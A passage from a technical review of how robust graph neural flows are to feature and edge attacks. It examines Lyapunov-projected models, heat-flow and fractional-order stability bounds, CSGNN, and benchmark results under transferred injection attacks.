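A pendulum shows how the last condition can fail. Its energy is $p^2/2 + 1 - \cos q$, with valleys at multiples of $2\pi$. Suppose it starts with $p = q > 0$. If the starting value is below about 1.48, the pendulum stays in the valley around zero, but above that it swings over the top into the next valley. The theorem guarantees a safe region around the bottom of the valley, but does not determine how large the region is or whether a class boundary runs through it.

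Two solutions that swing within the same valley can drift apart even though the bottom is stable. Wide swings take longer than narrow ones, so two pendulums with slightly different starting points gradually fall out of step. Their difference cannot exceed the width of the swing, which is an improvement on the exponential separation in the previous example.

### Forcing a flow to lose energy

Chu and colleagues make the flow dissipate energy, whereas HANG conserves it. They use Lyapunov's direct method, which proves that an equilibrium is stable without solving the equation. The method requires a function $V$ that has its minimum at the equilibrium and decreases along every other solution. If $V$ also lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance from the equilibrium and falls at a rate of at least $cV$ for some constant $c > 0$, solutions converge to the equilibrium exponentially.

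Usually a mathematician receives an equation and looks for a suitable $V$. Chu and colleagues learn $V$ and change the equation to suit it. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the right-hand side of an existing flow, such as GRAND, GraphBel or GraphCON. The quantity

$$\phi = \nabla V^{\top}\mathcal{F} + cV$$

is positive exactly when $V$ fails to decrease fast enough. The projected flow corrects this:

$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{F} & \text{if } \phi \le 0 \\[4pt] \mathcal{F} - \nabla V\,\dfrac{\phi}{\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

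Multiplying the second line by $\nabla V^{\top}$ gives $-cV$, so $V$ falls at exactly the required rate. For example, with $V = \lVert u \rVert^2$, $c = 1$, the state $(1, 0)$ and the velocity $(1, 1)$, the state is moving away from the origin and $\phi = 3$. The projection changes the velocity to $(-0.5, 1)$, which reverses the outward motion and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

The function $V$ comes from an input-convex neural network, meaning a network whose output is a convex function of its input. Each layer applies a convex, non-decreasing function to a weighted sum, and the weights on the previous layer's outputs must be positive. Sums and compositions of this kind preserve convexity. With $g$ for this network and $U$ for the feature matrix,

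$$V(U) = \sigma\big(g(U) - g(0)\big) + \lVert U \rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ is a smoothed version of the function that sets negative values to zero. At $U = 0$ both terms vanish, and everywhere else the second term is positive. The minimum is therefore at the origin, whatever the network learns.

Chu and colleagues observe that stable equilibria of different classes might lie close together, so they add a final fully connected layer with an orthogonality constraint to separate them. They first train the base flow until its training accuracy stops fluctuating, then train the function $V$ and the separating layer. They take the steady accuracy as a sign that the flow has reached an equilibrium, but it shows only that the weights have settled, and the features may still be changing when the solver stops.

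The resulting models have names such as IL-GRAND and IL-GraphBel, where IL stands for integer-order Lyapunov. The versions with a fractional time derivative have the prefix FL.

### What the Lyapunov proof certifies

The proof for the integer-order models is short. The projection ensures that $V$ decays at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. Since $V$ lies between $\lVert U \rVert^2$ and $K\lVert U \rVert^2$ for some constant $K$, the features satisfy

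$$\lVert U(t) \rVert \le \sqrt{K}\,\lVert U(0) \rVert\, e^{-ct/2}$$

Chu and colleagues describe this as certified robustness, but the guarantee is that all features of all nodes tend to zero. The distance between a clean and an attacked solution therefore tends to zero, but so does the distance between any two classes. The bound contains no margin and no lower limit on the differences the classifier needs.

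With $V = \lVert x \rVert^2$, the two-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues, which has rates −1 and −5, satisfies the decay condition for every $c$ up to 2, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The certificate therefore applies in full, even though a perturbation grows 55-fold per unit of time relative to the coordinate that carries the class.

The plan to give each class its own equilibrium also conflicts with the formulas. At an equilibrium the projected velocity is zero, so the decay condition becomes $0 \le -cV$. This forces $V = 0$ and hence $U = 0$, so the origin is the only equilibrium. A convex function cannot have two separate minima in any case.

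The separating layer cannot undo this shrinkage within the proof. If the orthogonality constraint applies to the layer's weights, the layer preserves or reduces distances, so points that have nearly merged stay close together. If the constraint applies to the features, as the formula suggests, the layer enlarges the shrunken features again, along with any remaining perturbation.

Chu and colleagues compare their models to an associative memory, which corrects a small disturbance as long as the state stays in the right basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to one equilibrium. In the equation $\dot x = x - x^3$, for example, the basins of the equilibria at 1 and -1 meet at 0. A node that starts at 0.3 therefore ends at 1 unless an attack lowers it by at least 0.3, which is its certified radius. Such a guarantee requires at least two equilibria, one per class, and a known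 distance to the boundary between their basins. The projected flow has only one basin, which contains every possible input, and the paper states no radius.

The fractional-order proof follows the same pattern, with the slower decay of the Mittag-Leffler function in place of the exponential. It also has a gap, because it relies on a theorem that requires the fractional derivative of $V$ to be at most $-\alpha_3\lVert U \rVert^2$, for a positive constant $\alpha_3$, but the projection enforces $-\alpha_3\lVert U \rVert$. The enforced condition implies the required one only if $\lVert U \rVert \le 1$. For convex $V$, the fractional derivative of $V$ never exceeds $\nabla V^{\top}$ times that of $U$, so the gap could probably be closed by projecting along $\nabla V$ to enforce the bound with the squared norm. The repaired theorem would still show only that the features tend to zero.

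Chu and colleagues analyse perturbed starting features, not changed edges. The decay bound also holds on an attacked graph, because the projection corrects whatever equation the attacked edges produce, and $V$ does not depend on the edges. But the bound guarantees only that the features on the original and attacked graphs both shrink towards zero. It does not limit how much the predictions on the two graphs differ when the flow stops at time $T$.

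## Theory of stability when edges are added or removed

When only edges change, the clean and attacked solutions start at the same point but follow different equations. Contraction does not stop them from moving apart, because it limits the distance between two solutions of the same equation.

### A bound for heat flow

Let $L$ be a symmetric Laplacian, normalised or not, and let $L'$ be the Laplacian after the attack. The clean features follow $\dot x = -Lx$ and the attacked ones $\dot y = -L'y$, with $y(0) = x(0)$. Their difference $\delta = y - x$ then satisfies

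$$\dot\delta = -L'\delta + (L - L')\,x$$

The first term smooths the difference. The second keeps adding to it, in proportion to how differently the two Laplacians act on the current features. The solution is

$$\delta(t) = \int_0^t e^{-(t-s)L'}\,(L - L')\,e^{-sL}x(0)\,\mathrm{d}s$$

Neither exponential can lengthen a vector, because no eigenvalue of $L$ or $L'$ is negative. With the norm of a matrix meaning the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, this gives

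$$\lVert e^{-tL} - e^{-tL'} \rVert \le t\,\lVert L - L' \rVert$$

The left-hand side cannot exceed 1, because both exponentials have eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when $t\,\lVert L - L' \rVert$ is below 1.

Adding an edge between a and c turns the three-node path into a triangle. With equal averaging weights and the starting values $(1, 0, 0)$, the flow on the triangle is

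$$y(t) = \tfrac13(1,1,1) + \tfrac13 e^{-3t/2}(2,-1,-1)$$

| Node | Time 1, path | Time 1, triangle | Time 3, path | Time 3, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.341 |
| b | 0.216 | 0.259 | 0.249 | 0.330 |
| c | 0.100 | 0.259 | 0.226 | 0.330 |

At time 1, c is 0.26 with the new edge instead of 0.10 without it, and the gap between a and c is 0.22 instead of 0.37. The edge also changes the node values permanently, since they all now tend to ⅓ instead of ¼. The limit is higher because a has gained an edge and so has more weight in the degree-weighted average.

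The bound is loose here. The edge changes the symmetric normalised Laplacian by 0.64, so the bound allows starting features of length 1 to change by up to 0.64 at time 1. The largest actual change for any such features is 0.19.

### Node degree sets the size of the effect

Suppose a node has $d$ neighbours whose values average $m$. Linking it to another node with value $x_j$ changes that average by $(x_j - m)/(d+1)$. The change is half of the difference $x_j - m$ if the node has one neighbour, and a hundredth if it has 99.

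A random walk extends this to the whole flow. The value of node $i$ at time $t$ is the average starting value found by a walker that leaves $i$ and jumps to a random neighbour about once per unit of time. Let one walker move on the clean graph and another on the attacked graph. They can make the same jumps until the second one takes a new edge. If new edges carry at most a share $w$ of the weight at any node, this happens by time $t$ with a probability of at most $1 - e^{-wt}$. With $R$ for the range of the starting values, no node's value can change by more than

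$$R\,(1 - e^{-wt})$$

If an attacker adds $k$ edges to a node of degree $d$, then $w = k/(d+k)$. Removing $k$ of its $d$ edges gives $w = k/d$, as long as at least one remains.

| Degree before the attack | Share $w$ of one new edge | Largest possible change by time 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 78% of the range |
| 4 | 0.2 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3% |

The average degree in Cora is 4, so a single edge can matter at a typical node. The number of attacked nodes does not appear in the bound. An attacker who adds one edge to each of a thousand nodes can move each about as far as if it were the only target.

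Normalisation protects well-connected nodes. With the unnormalised Laplacian, adding an edge gives $\lVert L - L' \rVert = 2$ whatever the degrees of its endpoints, and the bound becomes useless at time ½.

The same argument applies to linear GRAND if the attention scores stay fixed, with $w$ as the attention weight on the new neighbours. A false edge that receives 5% of a node's attention can change that node's value by at most 14% of the range by time 3. Learned attention can therefore improve or weaken robustness, depending on how much weight it gives the attacker's edges.

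### The argument from heat on continuous spaces

Song and colleagues base their case for flows on a theorem from 1998 about heat in continuous space. It compares two materials whose conductivities, $K$ and $\tilde K$, vary from place to place. The heat kernel $p_t(x,y)$ describes how much heat released at $y$ reaches $x$ by time $t$. In $d$ dimensions, the two kernels satisfy

$$|p_t(x,y) - \tilde p_t(x,y)| \le t^{-d/2}\, e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/(ct)}\; G\big(t, \lVert K - \tilde K \rVert\big)$$

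where $G$ tends to zero as the conductivities approach each other. Their intuition is that heat travels along random paths, and a change in one region affects only the paths that cross it. The two walkers above are the graph version of this idea.

The theorem itself does not carry over so easily, because it requires both conductivities to stay between fixed positive limits, and a missing edge has a conductivity of zero. A new edge can also join two distant parts of a graph, creating a shortcut that a bounded change of conductivity cannot. In the theorem, the factor $e^{-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/(ct)}$ keeps the influence between distant points small.

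Song and colleagues prove a separate result for graphs in their Proposition 1. If an attack adds a matrix $E$ to the adjacency matrix and $\varepsilon = \lVert E \rVert$ is small, the solutions differ by $O(\varepsilon)$, meaning at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. At any fixed time this agrees with the bound derived above. But the proposition assumes that $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, written $\varepsilon = o(1)$. The smallest possible attack on an ordinary citation graph changes one unweighted edge, which gives $\lVert E \rVert = 1$, so it does not satisfy the assumption. The change in the normalised Laplacian can still be small, about $1/(d+1)$ for an edge between two nodes of high degree $d$.

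The proposition also requires every node to have at least one edge before and after the attack, so it does not cover attacks that isolate a node by deleting its only edge.

In their appendix, Song and colleagues derive a stronger estimate, $O(\varepsilon\, t\, e^{-\rho t})$ for some $\rho > 0$, which would make the effect of any small attack fade over time. The estimate is wrong because the decay factor requires all the Laplacian's eigenvalues to be positive, and a normalised Laplacian always has a zero eigenvalue. The entries of the corresponding eigenvector are the square roots of the node degrees, so changing edges also changes the part of the solution that never decays. On the three-node path, their symmetric flow from $(1,0,0)$ tends to $(0.25, 0.35, 0.25)$. On the triangle it tends to $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$, so the distance between the two solutions tends to 0.12 instead of zero.

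If both graphs are connected, the integral for $\delta$ gives a bound that levels off instead of decaying:

$$\lVert e^{-tL} - e^{-tL'} \rVert \le \lVert L - L' \rVert \left( \frac{1}{\lambda_2} + \frac{1}{\lambda_2'} \right)$$

Here $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_2'$ are the smallest nonzero eigenvalues before and after the attack. The first fraction comes from the part of the clean features that decays, and the second from the part that does not. Large sparse graphs often have a very small $\lambda_2$, which makes the bound very weak. No bound of this kind is possible when an edge joins two separate components. For example, if all values are 1 in one component and 0 in the other, the clean flow leaves them unchanged, while the attacked flow converges to the same value at every node.

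### Weights that respond to the attack

Nonlinear GRAND recomputes its attention as the features change, so one false edge can alter the weights of many genuine ones. Song and colleagues take a step in this direction with a lemma about Laplacians that vary over time. If $\varepsilon(\tau)$ is the size of the change at time $\tau$, they bound the difference between the solutions by

$$O\left(e^{-\rho t}\int_0^t \varepsilon(\tau)\,\mathrm{d}\tau\right)$$

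The lemma assumes that all features decay exponentially to zero, which is false even in the simplest special case, a constant Laplacian. Applying the lemma also requires knowing $\varepsilon(\tau)$ in advance, but in nonlinear GRAND the change in the weights depends on the difference in features that the lemma is supposed to bound. Song and colleagues implemented this feature-dependent case but left its analysis to future work.

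The gap matters, as the earlier node with two neighbours held at 1 and −1 shows. Its value follows $\dot v = \tanh(3v) - v$. A false edge to another node held at 1 changes this to

$$\dot v = \tanh\big(3v + \tfrac12 \ln 2\big) - v$$

With attention that depends on features, the node starts at −0.05 and reaches about −0.87 at time 3 without the edge and 0.91 with it, a difference of about 1.8. With constant equal weights, the same edge would change the node's value by only 0.32, and the random-walk bound would rule out any change above 1.3.

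### Bounds for layered networks

Ordinary graph networks have stability theorems too. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, study networks whose layers apply graph filters, which are polynomials in a symmetric matrix $S$ such as the adjacency matrix or the Laplacian:

$$H(S) = \sum_k h_k S^k, \qquad h(\lambda) = \sum_k h_k \lambda^k$$

A filter multiplies the eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $h(\lambda)$. They assume that $|h(\lambda)| \le 1$ and that $h$ has Lipschitz constant $C$. If the attacked matrix differs from $S$ by at most $\varepsilon$ after the best relabelling of nodes, then on a graph with $N$ nodes

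$$\lVert H(S) - H(S') \rVert \le C\,(1 + \delta_v\sqrt N)\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

The number $\delta_v$ measures how far the eigenvectors of the perturbation are from those of $S$, and it never exceeds 8. For a network with $K$ layers and $F$ features per hidden layer, the bound has an additional factor of $K F^{K-1}$.

Like the heat-flow bound, this one is linear in the size of the change, but its constants can be very large. For a two-layer network with 64 hidden features on Cora, the factor multiplying $C\varepsilon$ can reach 53,000. Gama and colleagues call their bounds loose. They intended them for cases such as graphs estimated from noisy data or graphs that change over time, and they exclude deliberately crafted attacks.

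It would be a mistake to conclude from these constants that flows are more stable. The heat flow is itself one of these filters, with $h(\lambda) = e^{-t\lambda}$ and $C = t$, so the general theorem gives it the factor $1 + \delta_v\sqrt N$ as well. The direct proof avoids that factor, but an equally direct proof works for repeated averaging. If $S$ and $S'$ never lengthen a vector, then

$$\lVert S^K - S'^K \rVert \le K\,\lVert S - S' \rVert$$

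because each of the $K$ layers contributes at most $\lVert S - S' \rVert$. Layers play the role of time. The random-walk argument gives almost the same answer for both. If the new edges have a share of 0.2, three averaging layers can change a value by at most 49% of the range, and the flow at time 3 by at most 45%.

In the three-node example, when the attacker adds the edge, one ordinary averaging layer moves c from 0 to 0.5, while the flow at time 1 moves it by only 0.16. Continuous time does not explain this advantage, because discrete layers that keep half of each node's old value do nearly as well. Two such layers, which are Euler steps of length 0.5, move c by 0.19.

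A second theorem of Gama and colleagues comes closer to showing a real advantage for heat flow. It covers relative perturbations, which have the form $S' = S + ES + SE$ with a small matrix $E$, as when all edge weights grow by 1%. The relevant constant is the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$. This is at most $1/e$ (about 0.37) for heat flow, however long the flow runs, but can be as large as $2K$ for $K$ plain averaging layers.

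But adding an edge is not a small relative perturbation. Turning a three-node path into a triangle changes the unnormalised Laplacian by $EL + LE$ with $\lVert E \rVert = 1$. For the normalised Laplacian, no $E$ satisfies $L' = L + EL + LE$, where $L$ belongs to the path and $L'$ to the triangle. The vector $v = (1, \sqrt2, 1)$ satisfies $Lv = 0$, so $v^{\top}(L + EL + LE)v$ is zero for every $E$, but $v^{\top}L'v \approx 0.17$.

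Training can also make layered networks more stable. Gama and colleagues tested this on movie ratings, using a graph that links movies with similar ratings, by penalising large values of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ during training. This network responded less to changes in the graph than an unpenalised one, and its prediction error was about the same, 0.83 compared with 0.84.

These theorems cover only some graph neural networks. In *Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the same theory, Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020) explain that the stability results apply to networks that aggregate over immediate neighbours, such as GCN, because each layer is a filter of order 1. They treat attention networks as a different class, so GAT and nonlinear GRAND lack an edge-stability theorem.

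### Does a smaller fractional order give more protection?

In a later study of FROND, the family of flows with a fractional time derivative, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) answer yes. Their paper, *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics*, supports the claim with three theorems. Let $M$ be the Lipschitz constant of the right-hand side, $\beta$ the order of the derivative and $E_\beta$ the Mittag-Leffler function.

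1. If the starting features change by $\varepsilon$, the solutions differ by at most $c_1\,\varepsilon\, E_\beta(MT^\beta)$ up to time $T$.
2. If the right-hand side changes by at most $\varepsilon$, as it does when an attacker alters edges, they differ by at most $c_2\,\varepsilon\, E_\beta(MT^\beta)$.
3. If $M < 1$ and $T$ is large enough, $E_\beta(MT^\beta)$ increases with $\beta$ on any interval from a positive number to 1.

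The first two come from a textbook on fractional equations. Together with the third, they imply that a lower order gives a tighter bound.

The stability results depend on the conditions in the third theorem. The factor is $e^{MT}$ for $\beta = 1$ and also has a closed form for $\beta = ½$, which makes comparison easy.

| $M$ | $T$ | Factor for $\beta = 1$ | Factor for $\beta = ½$ |
|---|---|---|---|
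| ½ | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| ½ | 3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| ½ | 10 | 148 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 109 |
| 2 | 3 | 403 | about 325,000 |

With $M = 2$ the conclusion is reversed, and the lower order has a much weaker bound. This is because the main term in the proof is $\frac{1}{\beta}\exp(M^{1/\beta}T)$, and lowering $\beta$ shrinks $M^{1/\beta}$ if $M$ is below 1 but enlarges it if $M$ is above 1.

Plain averaging flows are in the second group. If no node links to itself, each row of $A - I$ contains −1 and positive entries that add up to 1, so $M$ is 2 when distance is measured as the largest change at any node. $M$ also exceeds 1 with symmetric normalisation and Euclidean distance. The third theorem therefore does not apply to plain averaging flows, although they are the simplest version of the model it is meant to explain.

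The time $T$ may also have to be large, because the proof requires $MT^\beta > 1$. For $M = ½$, this means $T > 4$ if $\beta = ½$ and $T > 1,024$ if $\beta = 0.1$.

Comparing two upper bounds does not show which model changes less. These bounds grow with time even for diffusion, where the actual differences stay bounded. The three-node example allows an exact comparison, again with the new edge between a and c.

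| Flow | Time | c, path → triangle | Gap between a and c, path → triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.100 → 0.259 | 0.368 → 0.223 |
| Fractional, $\beta = ½$ | 1 | 0.100 → 0.226 | 0.428 → 0.322 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.226 → 0.330 | 0.050 → 0.011 |
| Fractional, $\beta = ½$ | 3 | 0.146 → 0.265 | 0.287 → 0.204 |

The edge moves c less in the fractional flow at time 1, and slightly more at time 3. The gap between a and c is more useful for a classifier, and the fractional flow preserves more of it at both times. At time 3 it keeps 71% of the gap, while the ordinary flow keeps 22%. The ordinary flow would also keep 71% if it stopped at time 0.69, so in this example the lower order helps by diffusing less.

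### CSGNN: a flow for the edges

All the models so far take the attacked graph as given. Eliasof and colleagues designed theirs, CSGNN (coupled dynamical systems graph neural network), to modify the graph as it runs. With $F$ for the node features and $A$ now for the adjacency matrix, the model is

$$\dot F = X(F, A), \qquad \dot A = Y(A)$$

The adjacency matrix evolves on its own, and the features evolve on whatever graph it has become. Euler steps turn both equations into layers. The feature layer is the one already described, built from differences across edges. The adjacency layer is

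$$A^{(l)} = A^{(l-1)} + h\,\sigma\big(M(A^{(l-1)})\big)$$

where $M$ is now a linear map with nine learned coefficients $k_1, \dots, k_9$. Two requirements dictate its form. Renumbering the nodes must not affect the result, and a symmetric matrix must stay symmetric. For nodes $i \ne j$ in a graph with $n$ nodes and no links from nodes to themselves, the formula reduces to

$$M(A)_{ij} = k_1 A_{ij} + \frac{k_3}{2n}(d_i + d_j) + \frac{k_5}{n^2}\sum_r d_r$$

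The other six coefficients involve the diagonal of the matrix. Node features do not appear anywhere. The first layer treats a false citation and a genuine one the same way if the degrees of their endpoints have the same sum. Later layers depend on more of the surrounding graph, but still not on what the papers are about.

Eliasof and colleagues measure changes to the adjacency matrix by the sum of absolute differences, or $\ell^1$ distance, in which one undirected edge counts as 2. They want each layer to leave this distance the same or reduce it, and to achieve this they fix

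$$k_1 = \alpha - \sum_{i=2}^{9} |k_i|, \qquad \alpha \le 0, \qquad 0 \le h \le \frac{2}{2\sum_{i=2}^{9}|k_i| - \alpha}$$

The case without the function $\sigma$ shows why this works. A difference in one entry spreads to other entries through $k_2$ to $k_9$, by at most $h\sum|k_i|$ in total. The negative coefficient $k_1$ removes at least that much from the entry itself. The limit on $h$ prevents the step from overshooting.

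The theorem claims the same for every $\sigma$ whose slope lies between 0 and 1, and this is false. Take two nodes, $k_4 = 1$, $\alpha = 0$ and the other free coefficients equal to zero. Then $k_1 = -1$, and $M$ subtracts the adjacency matrix and puts each node's degree on the diagonal. Let $\sigma$ set negative values to zero. If an edge joins the nodes, one layer gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} h & 1 \\ 1 & h \end{pmatrix}$$

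Without the edge, the matrix stays zero. The distance between the two graphs grows from 2 to $2 + 2h$, so it doubles at the largest permitted step, $h = 1$. This happens because $\sigma$ blocks the negative change that was supposed to offset the spreading. The proof does not account for this because it omits the slope of $\sigma$ from one term.

A leaky version of $\sigma$, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, has the same problem. With a slope of 0.01, increasing the size of $k_1$ a hundredfold would restore the guarantee but also require steps about fifty times shorter when $\alpha = 0$.

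### What happens to the features in CSGNN

Even a correct theorem about the adjacency matrix would not make the whole model contractive, as Eliasof and colleagues acknowledge. Two different graphs push the same features in different directions. They derive a bound for the case in which each feature layer is contractive on a fixed graph and each adjacency layer is contractive too. If the attacker changes the encoded features by $\varepsilon_1$ and the adjacency matrix by $\varepsilon_2$, then after $K$ layers

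$$\lVert F - F_* \rVert + \lVert A - A_* \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\Big(1 + \sum_{l=1}^{K} h_l \Lambda_l\Big)$$

The stars mark the attacked versions, and $\Lambda_l$ is the sensitivity of the feature update in layer $l$ to the adjacency matrix. This bound has the same form as the heat-flow bound, with a term that grows with depth and with the size of the attack. The estimate for $\Lambda_l$ is proportional to the largest feature difference across an edge, so edges between very different nodes do the most damage.

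The feature layer is also simpler than it looks. On an undirected graph, each edge contributes once in each direction, and for a leaky $\sigma$ with slope $s$ the two contributions combine to

$$\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) = (1+s)\,x$$

The nonlinearity cancels, so each feature layer is linear diffusion with an unnormalised Laplacian whose weights are the squared entries of $A$. Unlike in GRAND, a high degree therefore does not dilute the effect of a false edge unless the adjacency layers weaken that edge. Contraction also requires a small step size $h$, below about 0.02 for a hub with 99 neighbours and no recombination of feature channels.

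Eliasof and colleagues separately try to show that the whole continuous system contracts when distance is measured by $m_1\lVert A - A_* \rVert_1 + m_2\lVert F - F_* \rVert$ with suitable weights $m_1$ and $m_2$. Their final condition requires a sum of negative terms to be positive, which looks like a sign error. Their claim that the feature equation strictly contracts on a fixed graph is false, because adding the same amount to every node changes no difference across an edge, so two solutions that differ in this way stay equally far apart forever. The same zero eigenvalue undermines the decay factor for heat flow.

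Suppose the combined distance did contract. If the attacker changes only edges, the features start out equal, and the guarantee is

$$\lVert F(t) - F_*(t) \rVert \le \frac{m_1}{m_2}\,\varepsilon_2$$

The features may still move apart, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the weights. That ratio has to be large if the features are sensitive to the graph or if the difference between the adjacency matrices decays slowly.

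These theorems cannot explain why CSGNN withstands poisoning well in its published tests, because the feature layers of its most accurate version are not required to be contractive.

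## Attacks transferred from another model

In 2022, Song and colleagues tested graph neural flows against injection attacks transferred from a substitute model. Zhao and colleagues did the same in 2023, Kang and colleagues in 2024, and Chu and colleagues in 2026.

### How the experiments work

The substitute is a GCN. The target model trains on the clean graph, without the test nodes, and then classifies those nodes on the altered graph.

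| | 2022 | 2023, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | SPEIT, TDGIA | PGD, TDGIA, MetaGIA |
| Version of Cora | refined, 302 features | standard, 1,433 features |
| New nodes and edge limit, Cora | 50 and 50 | 60 and 20 |
| New nodes and edge limit, PubMed | 300 and 300 | 200 and 100 |

Training used 60% of the nodes and validation 10%. Song and colleagues tested on the 10% of nodes with the fewest edges. Zhao, Kang and their colleagues tested on 20% of the nodes, and their 2024 and 2026 experiments left out the 5% with the fewest edges and the 5% with the most. The 2023 experiments probably did the same, because the training, validation and test shares add up to only 90%. Song and colleagues averaged their results over 5 to 10 runs with different random seeds, and Chu and colleagues averaged theirs over 10.

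### Flows and layered networks in 2022

The table shows per cent accuracy before and after the SPEIT attack in Song and colleagues' experiments. GIN is a layered network that sums the neighbours' features instead of averaging them.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphBel | 75.9 | 61.9 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
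| Mean curvature flow | 76.0 | 60.7 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 88.5 | 87.1 |
| GRAND | 74.9 | 55.7 | 69.5 | 39.9 | 88.9 | 39.4 |
| Plain heat flow | 78.9 | 38.7 | 69.5 | 23.0 | 86.3 | 40.8 |
| GAT | 79.7 | 38.1 | 69.8 | 26.0 | 84.9 | 40.9 |
| APPNP | 83.1 | 36.8 | 70.8 | 22.2 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| GIN | 76.8 | 35.8 | 68.8 | 23.5 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| GNNGuard | 79.4 | 78.5 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

GraphBel lost 14 points on Cora, while GAT lost 42. Song and colleagues concluded from results like these that flows are intrinsically more robust to changed edges than other graph networks are.

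Their own figures for plain heat flow contradict this. Their stability proposition describes heat flow, yet SPEIT damaged that model about as badly as it damaged GAT on all three graphs. Under TDGIA, heat flow kept 60.3% on Cora, about the same as the 60.5% kept by the layered APPNP. GRAND, which is heat flow with learned attention, did better than GAT on Cora and Citeseer but collapsed on PubMed. Only the two flows that slow down at sharp feature differences held up on all three graphs.

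APPNP and GIN lost no accuracy under attack on PubMed, although they are layered networks. They were still less accurate under attack than GraphBel, because their clean accuracy was about ten points lower. A network that makes little use of the edges would also have modest accuracy and be unaffected by injected nodes.

The results on three more graphs are also mixed. On Coauthor, a graph of researchers who have published together, SPEIT reduced GraphBel's accuracy from 95.8% to 94.8% and GAT's from 92.8% to 2.6%. On a graph of computer products that customers buy together, GraphBel fell from 87.9% to 84.9%, while GIN stayed at 86.4%. On Flickr, a graph of images, GraphBel's accuracy was 49.4% before the attack and 49.8% after it. This is poor evidence of robustness, because GIN and another layered network, GraphSAGE, both scored 49.71% in every run under attack. That figure is probably the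 share of the largest class, and GraphBel did not exceed it even before the attack.

Song and colleagues also tried a heat flow in which a single learned number sets the speed of diffusion on every edge. On Citeseer under SPEIT, this version reached 54.6%, compared with 23.0% for the fixed-speed flow. Both equations have the same form, so much of the difference between flows may come from how fast they diffuse.

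### Filtering out suspicious edges

The most robust model on Cora and Citeseer was GNNGuard, which is not a flow. Zhang and Zitnik published it in 2020, on the assumption that genuine edges mostly join similar nodes. Each layer compares the current features of the two nodes on every edge, removes the edges whose nodes differ most, and gives less weight to other suspicious edges. An ordinary GCN layer then runs on the remaining edges. This comparison makes injected nodes easy to detect when the features an attacker has tuned to do harm are unlike those of neighbouring nodes.

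Song and colleagues combined the filter with GraphBel by replacing the GCN layer with a Beltrami flow. The table gives accuracy under SPEIT.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphBel alone | 61.9 | 66.5 | 86.7 |
| GNNGuard with GCN | 78.5 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| GNNGuard with GraphBel | 73.0 | 69.9 | 87.7 |

The filter raises GraphBel's accuracy on Cora by 11 points, and the attack then causes no loss of accuracy. But when both models use the filter, GCN is 5.5 points more accurate than GraphBel on Cora and 3.3 points less accurate on PubMed. On Citeseer, the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs.

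SPEIT and TDGIA are not designed to evade such a filter. Chen and colleagues later designed injection attacks that keep new nodes similar to their neighbours, so GNNGuard's near-perfect scores here probably overstate its protection.

### The same flows in 2023

Zhao and colleagues obtained very different results for GraphBel. The table gives accuracy before and after the PGD attack.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked |
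|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| GraphCON | 86.3 | 42.8 | 74.8 | 40.6 | 88.8 | 45.1 |
| GraphBel | 86.1 | 40.0 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 87.0 | 46.1 |
| GRAND | 87.5 | 39.7 | 75.0 | 36.7 | 88.4 | 44.6 |
| GAT | 87.6 | 38.3 | 67.9 | 32.7 | 87.4 | 48.9 |
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 72.6 | 30.7 | 88.5 | 39.0 |

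On Cora, GRAND and GraphBel were less than two points more accurate than GAT. All three were far below the 61.75% that Chen and colleagues measured for a network without edges. On PubMed, GAT had a higher average accuracy than GRAND, GraphBel and GraphCON, though its runs varied by 13 points. HANG and HANG-quad were the only flows that stayed accurate on all three graphs. The TDGIA and MetaGIA attacks gave similar results.

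Other flows did have an advantage over GAT on some graphs. When the attacker targeted chosen nodes in the graph of computer products, GraphBel kept 89.3% under PGD, close to HANG's 90.8%, while GAT fell to 35.7%. On Coauthor, GRAND kept 74.7% under PGD and GAT 34.2%, but under TDGIA GRAND kept 5.1% and GAT 18.1%. HANG's lead was smaller on the citation graph of 169,343 papers, where it reached 58.3% under PGD, compared with 52.8% for GAT and 45.1% for GRAND.

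GRAND and GraphCON are also continuous-time models, but they did not resist the attacks as well as HANG did, so continuous time is not enough to make a model robust. The 2022 claim about flows in general should therefore cover only particular flows in particular configurations.

Part of HANG's lead may come from the use of a GCN as the substitute model. An attack tuned on a GCN exploits the way it averages over neighbours. This puts GCN at a disadvantage as a target, because the substitute has the same design. GRAND averages in a similar way, but HANG differentiates a learned energy, so the same changes to the graph may miss its weak points. HANG's accuracy on Cora falls further, to 67.7%, when the attacker uses HANG's own gradients.

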